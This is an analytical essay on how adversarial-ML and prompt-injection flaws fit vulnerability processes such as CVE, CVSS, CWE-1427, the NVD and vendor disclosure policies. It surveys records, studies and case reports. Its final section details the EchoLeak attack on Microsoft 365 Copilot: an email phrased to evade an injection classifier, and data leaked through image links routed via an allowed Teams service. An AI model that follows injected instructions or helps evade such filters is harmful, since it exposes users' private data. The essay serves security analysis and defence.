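In March 2020, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a note in its own series of vulnerability reports. It concerns gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's errors. The note warns that an attacker who can influence the items a model classifies can make it misclassify them. Suppose the model f gives an input x the label y. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

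|x′ − x| < ε and f(x′) = y′,

where ε limits the size of the change and y′ is whatever label the attacker wants. This cannot work for every ε, because a sufficiently tiny change will normally leave the label as it was. In practice, though, changes too small for a person to notice are often enough.

In one of the note's examples, an attacker doctors an audio clip so that a speech recogniser transcribes whatever the attacker chooses. In another, specially made glasses frames cause a face recognition system to mistake the wearer for somebody else. On a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. Attacks of this kind took from seconds to weeks of computing time.

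CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended several layers of ordinary protection around the model, along with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data and makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. It warned that cleaning up inputs before they reach the model does not work against an attacker who knows about the cleaning.

### From discovery to response

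Discovery would change least, because researchers were already looking for such flaws. One list had more than 1,900 papers on the subject since 2014. The people doing this work would become vulnerability researchers.

At the next stage, report intake, analysts decide how urgent each report is. Many organisations give weight to the CVSS score, although the standard warns against using it alone. Analysts assume a "reasonable worst case" and choose a value for each of eight metrics. Spring and colleagues chose these for VU#425163:

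| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker could force the error remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker could submit inputs without logging in |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model can change how the car or robot containing it behaves |
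| Confidentiality | None | They set this aside |
| Integrity | High | The attacker corrupts the model's output |
| Availability | High | A car forced to change lanes could crash |

Version 3.1 of CVSS converts the first four values into an exploitability score of 3.89 and the other four into an impact score of 5.76. When the scope has changed, the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08 and caps the result at 10:

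1.08 × (3.89 + 5.76) ≈ 10.4, which becomes 10.0.

The flaw therefore gets the maximum score even with no loss of confidentiality. Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They accepted that the flaw might be that bad, but suspected that the problem was with CVSS. A reasonable worst case is hard to define for an algorithm that developers can use in almost anything. The high availability value, for example, is based on a car crash. For an app that sorts holiday photos, an analyst might keep the first four values but set scope to unchanged, integrity to low and availability to none, which would lower the score to 5.3.

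Critics had already complained that CVSS did not suit industrial control systems, medical devices or robots. Spring and colleagues preferred a scheme that sets priorities according to the situation of each organisation involved. The CVSS fields in the published note are blank, so the 0 displayed on the page is not a useful score.

During analysis, a security team has to work out whether a flaw affects its own systems. It would need to know which products contain the flawed algorithm, but vendors rarely reveal that, and some might object that their choice of algorithm is a trade secret. Finding a countermeasure would be even harder. When a file-sharing service has a flaw, staff can at least keep the service off the internet, but Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to isolate a learning algorithm in a comparable way. Isolation is especially difficult for a malware detector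 because it has to examine files that attackers have made.

Coordination normally involves telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. For VU#425163 there was no particular vendor to tell, and the flaw had been public for years. Machine-learning researchers also tended to publish attacks without warning anyone, whereas security researchers usually give vendors time to prepare a fix. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that these customs would conflict, but did not predict which would prevail.

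Scanners and patches are used in the last stage, response. Spring and colleagues predicted that there would probably be no simple scans for flaws in learning algorithms. This would upend current practice, which relies heavily on scanners such as Nessus. Staff would have to identify affected systems mostly by hand, using notes in an inventory. Otherwise, the flaws could have CVE identifiers that nobody matched to a deployed system, and the identifiers would make no practical difference.

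Even with a complete inventory, owners might know only which systems were vulnerable and have no way to fix them. They could still restrict what each system can reach, or decide that a system was not worth the risk. This would help somewhat if they had adopted more vulnerable systems than they realised.

### One identifier for every neural network

Under the CVE rules of the time, two flaws received separate identifiers only if developers could fix them independently. Two web browsers with the same type of memory error received one each, because each developer repaired its own code. When the flaw was in a shared specification or function, all the affected products shared one identifier unless there was a secure way to use that specification or function. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, has known errors that can lead to vulnerabilities, but programmers know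 how to use it safely, so each product that failed to do so received its own identifier.

Spring and colleagues found no known secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they concluded that VU#425163 would need a single identifier covering every product that used gradient descent. MD5, an old method of computing short fingerprints of files, is a precedent. It has its own CVE identifier because attackers can create different files with the same fingerprint.

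The rules also required some reason to call the flaw a vulnerability, such as a violation of a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that a maximum acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy, since an attacker can repeatedly supply inputs that would otherwise be rare. They concluded that the flaw seemed to qualify for an identifier under a literal reading of the rules.

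Several of the paper's authors and their colleagues at CERT/CC nevertheless preferred to treat the flaw as a type of weakness, which would put it in the CWE catalogue. Nobody owns gradient descent, so it is unclear who should repair it, and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix vulnerabilities that have CVE identifiers, but the only known "fix" for this one was layered protection. A security team would also learn very little about a particular neural network from an identifier that almost all of them share. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

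### Flaws in particular models

A trained model is more like an ordinary product than an algorithm is. It has a definite version, and people may use it for years. There may even be a precedent for giving a model a CVE identifier. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but released no details.

The second thought experiment therefore gives identifiers to models. Its test case is a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from recognising the wearer as a person. Spring and colleagues called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

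A scanner could look up a named model. But developers had released Faster R-CNN in several programming frameworks, and others had built models from it. Somebody would have to decide which versions shared the flaw, then find which products contained them. Even then, a match would show only that the model was on the list, not whether the T-shirt worked on the owner's cameras.

The advice in such a record could be much more specific than the advice in VU#425163. A site worried about the T-shirt could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. These mitigations depend on how the owner uses the model, and they don't remove the flaw itself, because nobody knew which lines of code to change to do that.

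The approach would also have drawbacks. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Every machine-learning system would therefore come with open CVEs, most of them probably scoring above 9.0, and researchers might become less willing to share their models. Spring and colleagues estimated that the approach would add at most several hundred records a year to the roughly 20,000 the CVE Program was already assigning. That estimate seems inconsistent with every released system having open records, unless the people assigning identifiers ignored most models.

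A thought experiment like this can show where a procedure lacks something it needs, such as a responsible owner, a version number or a fix, and where written rules conflict with professional habits. It cannot show how often attackers exploit these flaws or how many a real scanner would miss. The prediction about scanning was informed, but it rested partly on vendors' secrecy, which could change. Both test cases involve misclassification, so their lessons apply only partly to prompt injection, where an attacker can write an instruction in ordinary language and the harm often depends on what the application lets the model do.

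### Does a manipulable model have a vulnerability?

Some specialists argue that a model's susceptibility to manipulation does not belong in the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for any suggested record: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. The company says almost all attacks fail both tests.

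NVIDIA compares a model to a database under SQL injection. The database runs the query as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let an attacker write it. In the same way, if a jailbreak succeeds, the application has failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. If someone copies a model by sending it many queries, the service has failed to control access or has returned too much detail. If opening a model file runs malicious code, the fault is in the software framework that loads it.

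The best reason to accept this view is that an application has an owner who can release a new version, and a scanner can then find the old one. Nobody can act on a record that only repeats that models are susceptible to adversarial examples. The view fits David C's advice to use ordinary code outside a confused model to limit what it can do.

However, the recruiting system's flaw cannot be repaired in the same way as SQL injection, because the system has no equivalent of a parameterised query. It is reasonable to require the application to limit what the model can do, but requiring it to detect every hostile input runs into the problems with filters described earlier.

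The first test also depends on what counts as a model's intended function. If a chatbot's intended function includes refusing certain requests, a successful jailbreak is a failure of that function. NVIDIA points out that a model fooled by a hostile input is still applying its parameters as trained, but the faulty Apache server had a vulnerability even though it was executing its code as written.

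On the second test, experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that all models are susceptible, but to very different degrees. A buyer could use that information, although a test score might convey it better than a CVE record. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, gives another reason for identifiers. If each researcher describes a poisoning attack differently, security teams have more trouble writing detection rules and setting deadlines for repairs. A shared name can therefore be useful even before a patch exists.

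NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberate data poisoning. An attacker who plants a backdoor has compromised a particular set of weights, which a team can identify and replace. A scanner could match that file as it would match a faulty library, but only after somebody had found the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed how difficult that can be. NVIDIA adds that checking where data and model files came from will often deal with poisoning better than a CVE.

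An alternative view is that a system has a vulnerability if an outsider can obtain private data, whether the cause was a memory error or a persuasive sentence. The CERT/CC definition supports this view because it is not limited to coding defects. Microsoft (2023) applies a related test to prompt injection, counting the ability to insert text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text can substantially change the model's behaviour. Unlike NVIDIA, Microsoft also counts altered inputs that manipulate a model's response as vulnerabilities.

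CVE-2024-3303 shows how the outcome-based approach can work. The record, listed on GCVE's public catalogue page *CWE-1427*, describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for an entry about a task or problem. The record lists the affected versions, including 17.8 and later versions before 17.8.2, so a version-based scanner can find the flaw even though it involves manipulation.

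NVIDIA could reply that this record supports its position, since the identifier belongs to the application. A clean scan after the upgrade also wouldn't show that the model had become harder to fool. The developer might have closed only the route by which data left, and the next attack may use a different one.

Outcomes can also be hard to judge. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that people may wear sunglasses to make face recognition harder, and that such expected behaviour is difficult to separate from worrying attacks. The recruiting system has the same difficulty with a candidate who exaggerates. A leak of private files is much easier to judge, so the outcome-based view works best where an organisation has already decided who may see or do what.

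The CWE catalogue now offers something like the compromise that the CERT/CC analysts preferred. MITRE lists prompt injection as a type of weakness, CWE-1427, and individual products can still receive CVEs for their own failures. By late November 2026, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, linked 32 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427. Nobody has found a proper way to neutralise the input for language models, although the weakness's official name, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", suggests that one exists.

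### Mitigation, disclosure and the comparison with malware

Whatever these flaws are called, someone has to decide what to tell vendors and users about them. CSET's report *Securing AI* argued that disclosures should emphasise mitigations over patches. Patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the problem only partly, and they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. Vendors may therefore leave systems vulnerable, as they do with old software they no longer support. CSET expected responsibility to shift towards users, and wanted disclosures to inform them as well as vendors.

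This advice gives users something to act on when no complete fix exists. But it shifts responsibility to users, who can rarely retrain a model or see how it works and may be the people least able to reduce the risk. A vendor might also use the difficulty of patching as an excuse for not trying. CSET's advice is more convincing about things users control, such as which files an assistant can open.

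CSET also recommended that disclosures include working demonstrations of attacks more often, because models may differ between users and a version number may not show whether a particular system is vulnerable. CSET observed that attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and had been less disruptive in the real world than in the laboratory, partly because researchers ignored obstacles such as poor lighting and noisy data. That caution was fair for physical attacks using glasses frames or road stickers, but it applies less well to a sentence in a CV, which reaches the model intact.

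Participants in a workshop that CSET held with Stanford in 2022 reached a more conservative conclusion about procedure. In the workshop report, Musser and colleagues, including Spring and a vice president of NVIDIA, wrote that retraining a model to remove a flaw may be expensive, harm performance on normal inputs, or not be feasible. A flaw may also disappear when an organisation retrains its model on new data, or affect only some customised copies. Participants nevertheless thought existing processes, including CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure, were probably broad enough for many types of AI vulnerability. They did not think the differences justified separate processes, but they warned against giving the work to existing security teams without more training and resources.

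Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* puts more weight on the differences. The company considers poisoning and evasion (fooling a model with altered inputs) to be outside the scope of CVE, and supports a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI threats. The two positions are partly compatible, since Musser and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a trusted place to share reports of attacks, and Spring and colleagues noted that other industries already have specialised groups for this purpose.

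Others would exclude most prompt injections from vulnerability disclosure. mbgsec's security blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* compares them to malware. Researchers don't privately report each new piece of malware to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, because any general-purpose operating system can run harmful programs. They publish its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so that others can block it, and nobody claims to have fixed malware. Similarly, an agent that can do things for its user can do them for an attacker who takes control of it, and blocking one prompt leaves countless others. The post argues that private reports followed by announcements of a "fix" give users a false sense of security, and that public demonstrations would help them judge the risk.

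The comparison explains well why blocking a prompt is not a patch. It is less useful for planning a defence, because a fingerprint identifies only an exact file and an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds. Publishing a working attack immediately may also expose users before the vendor has time to restrict what the agent can do. mbgsec concedes that disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the problem, and recommends that reports focus on the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. For example, a report could describe an assistant that can read private files and send their contents to outsiders. A vendor can change that design without making the model immune to manipulation.

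### The CVE Program's playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to turn these arguments into guidance. On 1 October 2025, its AI Working Group presented the board with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft is meant to clarify when flaws in these products should receive CVE identifiers. It focuses on issues such as prompt injection and deserialisation bugs, in which loading a model file can run an attacker's code.

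The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, but it allows exceptions, and the group's inclusion of prompt injection means records like GitLab's are still possible. The board discussed the need for precise guidance on separating vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, a distinction that had divided CERT/CC's analysts five years earlier. There was also broad support for publishing case studies of how organisations assign identifiers.

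The group grew out of informal meetings that the CVE Program (2024) discussed in August 2024. The CVE Program (2025) scheduled a first draft for review in May, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records. By mid-2025 the group had also compiled a sample of AI-related CVEs to help the people working on CWE and CVSS.

In October the board was still considering whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it is unclear whether a final version has appeared. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI in July 2026, which focused on using AI to find flaws in software. Participants said their workload had risen sharply, with many duplicate and false reports, and was hard to sustain. Under these conditions, the influx of critical model flaws that Spring and colleagues imagined would be even harder to handle, particularly if nobody could fix them.

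## What vulnerability records and vendor policies contain

While the CVE Program worked on its guidance, people kept assigning identifiers to AI flaws, and researchers began to count them. The counts indicate how many AI flaws a version-based scanner could check for, and vendors' policies affect which flaws people report.

### AI flaws in the CVE catalogue

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 of them (1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as flaws in the libraries that AI products depend on. The other third (0.52% of all records) were "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on models themselves. Adversarial AI records became more common from 2024, but some kinds of attack hardly appeared.

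Maugeri sorted the records into three categories, not AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, using a system of language-model agents in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. Even a small error rate would matter because adversarial records are rare. If the system wrongly put 0.1% of the other records in the adversarial category, about 130 of the 670 records there would be mistakes. An error rate of 0.5% could account for nearly all of them.

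The system could also miss relevant records, since a short CVE description may not mention that a model was involved. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed records and using full advisories and more advanced language models. In research presented at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Obinna Okeke found that language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at naming the exact type of weakness, and that they might choose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong type within it. Maugeri's task was different but also required fine distinctions, so the system could make similar errors.

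The security company Trend Micro counted far more AI-related CVEs. According to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, it found more than 2,100 in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's total, up from about 1,600 in 2024. The 2024 figure alone is about 80% of Maugeri's total for the whole period. Growth cannot explain a gap this large, so the two counts must differ in what they treat as AI-related, in their errors, or in both.

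In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisory database for terms connected with language models. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, few enough for people to read. The most common CWE labels were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). They found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

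Two of them then read 100 randomly chosen advisories for software that runs language models or often accompanies them. This time they classified each advisory by how an attack could reach the flaw, using OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection played a part in 18. In ten of those 18, the application also gave the model too much power to act, and in ten of the 18 it used the model's output without adequate checks.

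A typical attack of this kind starts with text that influences the model. The model then fills in the details of a tool request, and the application passes them to a component that runs commands. The CWE label usually describes only the last step, so anyone who counted labels alone would miss the manipulation in such cases. Five of the 18 advisories were labeled as command injection and four as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

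MITRE's catalogue of weakness types is also mostly about ordinary software. In April 2026, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed only four of the catalogue's 944 types as specific to AI. These four cover altered inputs that fool a recognition system, unchecked output from generative models, prompt injection, and unsafe settings for running a model. It also lists 13 general weaknesses that often appear in AI products. MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

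These findings support the view that AI security is largely ordinary software security, because most recorded AI flaws are in a component that someone can identify and replace, and scanners can help owners find it. But the catalogue was built for flaws of that kind, so they would probably make up most of it even if manipulation were common.

### An early record of model evasion

Some CVE records described attacks on models before prompt injection had its own weakness type. CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter for unwanted and malicious email, in versions up to 8 September 2019. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and study the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably.

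The record names a product, so a scanner could in principle match it, but the match would not show how easily an attacker could fool a particular customer's filter. NVIDIA's argument that identifiers belong to applications fits this case fairly well, because hiding the scores would remove the attacker's source of information without changing the model. The classifier might still make the same mistakes, but attackers would have more trouble finding them.

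### The records labelled as prompt injection

CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gives full details of ten of the 32 CVE records linked to CWE-1427. These ten have the highest CVE numbers and were all published between 20 October and 3 December 2026.

| Product | What an attacker could achieve | Remedy in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Kiro Web | Run commands in a customer's online workspace | Amazon fixed the service |
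| OpsTree REMS | Read the assistant's hidden instructions | None listed |
| IBM i | Gain administrator privileges | IBM's patches |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Get untrusted text into an agent's prompt | Version 2.53.0 |
| Vikunja veans | Make a coding agent change files or run commands | Version 2.7.1 |
| Strands Agents Tools | Obtain credentials from the agent's machine | Version 0.8.6, and new credentials |
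| Vibe-Trading | Run commands with full control of the machine | Version 0.1.7 |
| LangAlpha | Run code and steal stored secrets | None listed |
| Johnson Controls EasyIO installer | Get the installer to load the wrong file | None listed |
| Lavish | Read local files and send text to an agent | Version 0.1.43 |

Two of the ten appear to be mislabeled. The IBM record describes an "unqualified library call", in which a program loads a library without specifying exactly where to find it, so an attacker can substitute another. Its description doesn't mention a language model. The Johnson Controls record uses the name of the prompt injection weakness but describes a similar problem with where the installer looks for files. Even a count of 32 may therefore be too high.

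It may also be too low. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, so nobody could have used the label when most of the older records were written. The entry's guidance also suggests a different label may suit jailbreaks and cases where a prompt includes text from an untrustworthy third party, as in indirect prompt injection. Several of the ten records describe that kind of attack, so the people who assign labels evidently interpret the guidance differently.

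Of the eight records that involve language models, five list a version that fixes the problem. A scanner can find the older versions, as with the GitLab flaw, but nothing in the records suggests that the upgrades made any model harder to manipulate.

Many of the records describe failures in the software around the model, which ordinary code can repair. Vibe-Trading ran commands from the model without checking them against an approved list or asking a person. Lavish accepted requests without checking who had sent them, and its record also has three labels for ordinary weaknesses.

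A clean scan may mean little, even after an upgrade. In August 2026, CIRCL listed a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package that provides tools for agents. An attacker could exploit the flaw with a crafted prompt, and users could fix it by upgrading to version 0.8.5. On 28 October, Amazon published the record in the table, which covers a second flaw in versions from 0.1.0 up to but not including 0.8.6. Until then, a scan of version 0.8.5 would not have matched the second flaw, although it was already there. Ordinary software has the same problem, but its developers can look for the faulty code in advance, while agent developers must also consider how a manipulated model might use each tool.

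None of the ten records indicated that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds this information to the records, noted public demonstrations for four of the flaws and no known exploitation for the other six. The records therefore show what researchers and vendors found possible, which may differ from what attackers do.

### A flaw that depended on the model

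Amazon's Kiro Web is an online service in which AI agents write software. The vulnerability record CVE-2026-136267 describes the service's failure to separate data from markup, the text that tells a program how to treat what follows. If an agent repeated content that an attacker had prepared, the attacker might be able to run commands in the customer's workspace. Amazon rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1.

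The flaw depended on which model the agent used. The record lists DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-coder-next as examples. Two customers using the same version of Kiro Web could therefore have faced different risks if they had chosen different models. These model names appear only in the written description. The fields a scanner would use to match products list Kiro Web and a range of dates, from 18 May to 30 October 2026.

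Customers had nothing to scan or patch, because the software ran on Amazon's computers. Amazon had fixed the service by the time it published the record on 25 November, and it told customers that they did not need to act. Microsoft did much the same with EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant.

This arrangement let Amazon protect every customer at once, without waiting for each of them to install an update. But customers had to rely on the company to find the flaw, fix it and tell them about it. The record gave them a reason to check for past misuse, but they couldn't use it to check whether they were still exposed. Their scans would have shown the same results if Amazon had fixed the flaw without publishing a record.

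The CWE-1427 entry recommends three methods for finding prompt injection, none of which is a version lookup. Two are behavioural tests, in which a person or a program judges the results. Testers should start with known attacks and adapt them to the system. The third is a review of the product's design, which CIRCL's copy of the entry describes as working best alongside testing. The entry does not list scanning source code for known patterns.

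It also advises testers to repeat each test several times, because a model may respond differently to the same input, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. A single scan is enough to identify Apache 2.2.31, and the result stays correct until somebody changes the software. Test results for a hosted model may become outdated when the supplier updates the weights, even if the customer has changed nothing.

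### Missing records and unfixed flaws

Some AI flaws have CVE identifiers but are missing from databases that scanners use, such as the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In *Poster*, a short paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Ayala and Garcia (2025) studied reports from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in open-source software. Among the AI vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers, 44.4% were missing from the NVD. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after publication, compared with 0.3% for other software.

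Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports across AI and non-AI projects, but they do not give the number for AI alone. For each AI project, they gathered up to the 100 most recent reports from September 2023 to February 2025. The reports on other software came from September 2021 to September 2023, so its developers had more time to fix the flaws. The company Protect AI also bought huntr in mid-2023 and turned it into a platform for AI projects, which may have changed how people handled reports.

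The difference in repair rates is still too large to dismiss, but it is not evidence that models are hard to repair. The most common flaws in the AI projects were path traversal (11.3%), which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and poor access control (7.6%). Developers know how to fix both. Ayala and Garcia suggest that patches for AI software are complex to develop, but the difference could also arise because maintainers lack time.

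In a different sample, collected by Shifat and colleagues, about 80% of advisories had a fix at the time. These came from GitHub's advisory database, where maintainers may be more likely to publish once a fix is ready. The 49.5% figure should therefore not be taken to represent AI software in general.

Ayala and Garcia attribute the gaps in the NVD partly to NIST's interruption of its work in 2024 and to the volume of new vulnerabilities. Their data ended more than a year before NIST changed its policy, so the new policy did not cause these gaps. Missing records are also a different problem from records that lack details, which became more common in 2026.

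### What the NVD no longer adds

NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has therefore added details such as product lists only to the priority records described earlier. It also marked its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 as "Not Scheduled".

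NIST no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a record has supplied one. Losing this second assessment could matter for AI flaws, which Spring and colleagues found hard to score. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may not catch every serious flaw, and anyone can email NIST to ask for a score or missing details.

The policy applies to all software, but small AI projects may be especially likely to be left out because NIST wants to focus on flaws that could have widespread effects. A new open-source agent with few users is unlikely to qualify unless attackers start exploiting it or it meets the government's definition of critical software.

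If a record lacks a machine-readable product name and version range, a scanner that reports only exact matches will miss the vulnerable product, while one that accepts similar names may flag a product that isn't affected. At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers lead to such false alarms, which staff have to check by hand.

Vendors can supply the missing information themselves. All ten recent CWE-1427 records name a product and at least one affected version. Five also give the product's name in CPE, the standard format the NVD uses. Two others, for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, give a package URL, a standard address that identifies a software package and where it comes from. The remaining three, for REMS, Lavish and the Johnson Controls installer, give neither, so a scanner would have to rely on the product's ordinary name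 or get the details elsewhere.

Many scanner companies maintain their own databases, so NIST's decision does not affect all scanners equally. But it makes a clean result harder to interpret, because the owner needs to know which databases the scanner used and whether their records had enough detail to match.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

A flaw is more likely to get a record if the person who finds it can report it to someone who will act. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), University of Edinburgh researchers Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their policies.

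The policies of those 48 vendors contained 140 statements about whether a particular type of AI flaw was in scope, meaning that the vendor would accept reports of it. The table gives the numbers for some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure to enforce permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
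| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The small totals make percentages misleading. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 statements about it (71%), but those ten statements came from at most ten of the 264 vendors, or about 4%. Many of the other vendors might accept a prompt injection report under their general rules, but they did not tell researchers so.

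Vendors were most consistent when they defined a flaw by its result. When they wrote about the security of the whole system, such as access to data or permissions, they put the flaw in scope 29 times out of 32. This fits the outcome-based view of vulnerabilities from the previous section.

Vendors were less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". However, only two vendors gave the lack of a possible patch as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Eight excluded them because they saw no demonstrable effect on security, seven because they considered the behaviour expected, and five because of problems reproducing the flaw.

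Eight vendors, including OpenAI, offered a separate channel for reporting AI issues, such as a form or an email address, but paid no reward for these reports. Anthropic ran a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. Excluding jailbreaks from a reward programme is therefore weak evidence that a vendor ignores them, but it makes a CVE record less likely.

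The same caution applies to policies that don't mention AI. Piao and colleagues classified 115 vendors as silent, but one of them, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Only seven vendors with a reporting channel explicitly refused AI reports. The researchers also recorded 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them recent, so some of the exclusions may already be out of date.

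### What a missing record can show

Suppose the company with the recruiting system searches the CVE catalogue and finds no record of prompt injection in its product. The search tells the company that a scanner relying on the catalogue will report nothing. To infer that the system is safe, the company would also need to know how likely such a flaw is to produce a record. If that probability is r, and the catalogue contains no false records, then

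odds of a flaw after the search = odds before × (1 − r).

For a memory error in a popular library that many experts have studied, r might be as high as 0.9, so finding no record would cut the odds of a flaw by 90%. For a manipulation flaw, r might be only 0.05, and finding no record would cut the odds by just 5%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the studies give reasons to think that r is low for manipulation. The vendor may exclude the flaw, fix it without publishing a record, or describe it under another label. For a private system like the recruiter's, which the catalogue does not normally cover, r is practically zero.

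For similar reasons, the number of records doesn't measure how common manipulation is. Thousands of jailbreaks may succeed without producing a record, and a single record may describe a library flaw that affects thousands of products. Maugeri's count of 670 adversarial records is best understood as a minimum for what people had documented, and even that depends on how accurately the records were classified.

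Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving the vendors they studied. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, although few vendors accepted vulnerability reports about such problems. Security attacks and failures of capability or robustness together made up 29%. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably misses many attacks that vendors fixed quietly or that nobody noticed.

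## Case reports of up-to-date systems that were manipulated

Vulnerability records rarely show how an attack gets through a fully updated system. Researchers' case reports are more detailed and usually appear after the vendor has fixed the flaw. Readers can use them to compare what a scanner would have found beforehand, which boundary failed, and what the fix left unchanged.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

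Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for programs such as Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the question. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found that an outsider could use this process to steal data by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

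The email first had to pass Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. Aim Labs got past it by phrasing the email as a request to the human recipient. Ravia considers such requests inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, because one office worker might plausibly send them to another.

The email then stayed in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related topic. Copilot's search brought the email into the prompt, alongside the company's internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information it could find in the prompt, so text from outside the company controlled what the model did with the company's own data. Ravia's comparison with conventional software matches David C's description of a confused deputy.

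Copilot could not email the data outside the company, so the attack made it write the data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but missed some valid ways of writing them. An employee would still have had to click an ordinary link, so Aim Labs made the model present the address as an image, which browsers load automatically.

As a further safeguard, Copilot's web page let browsers load images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. But one of these sites hosted a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from this service, which forwarded the request, with the data inside, to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email.

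Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the product normally. It could expose anything in the model's prompt, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025 and published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. A customer's scanner would have reported nothing on 10 June, correctly, because the flaw was gone. It would also have reported nothing in April, when customers were still exposed. As with Kiro Web, customers had nothing to scan or patch, and as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting could have protected them.

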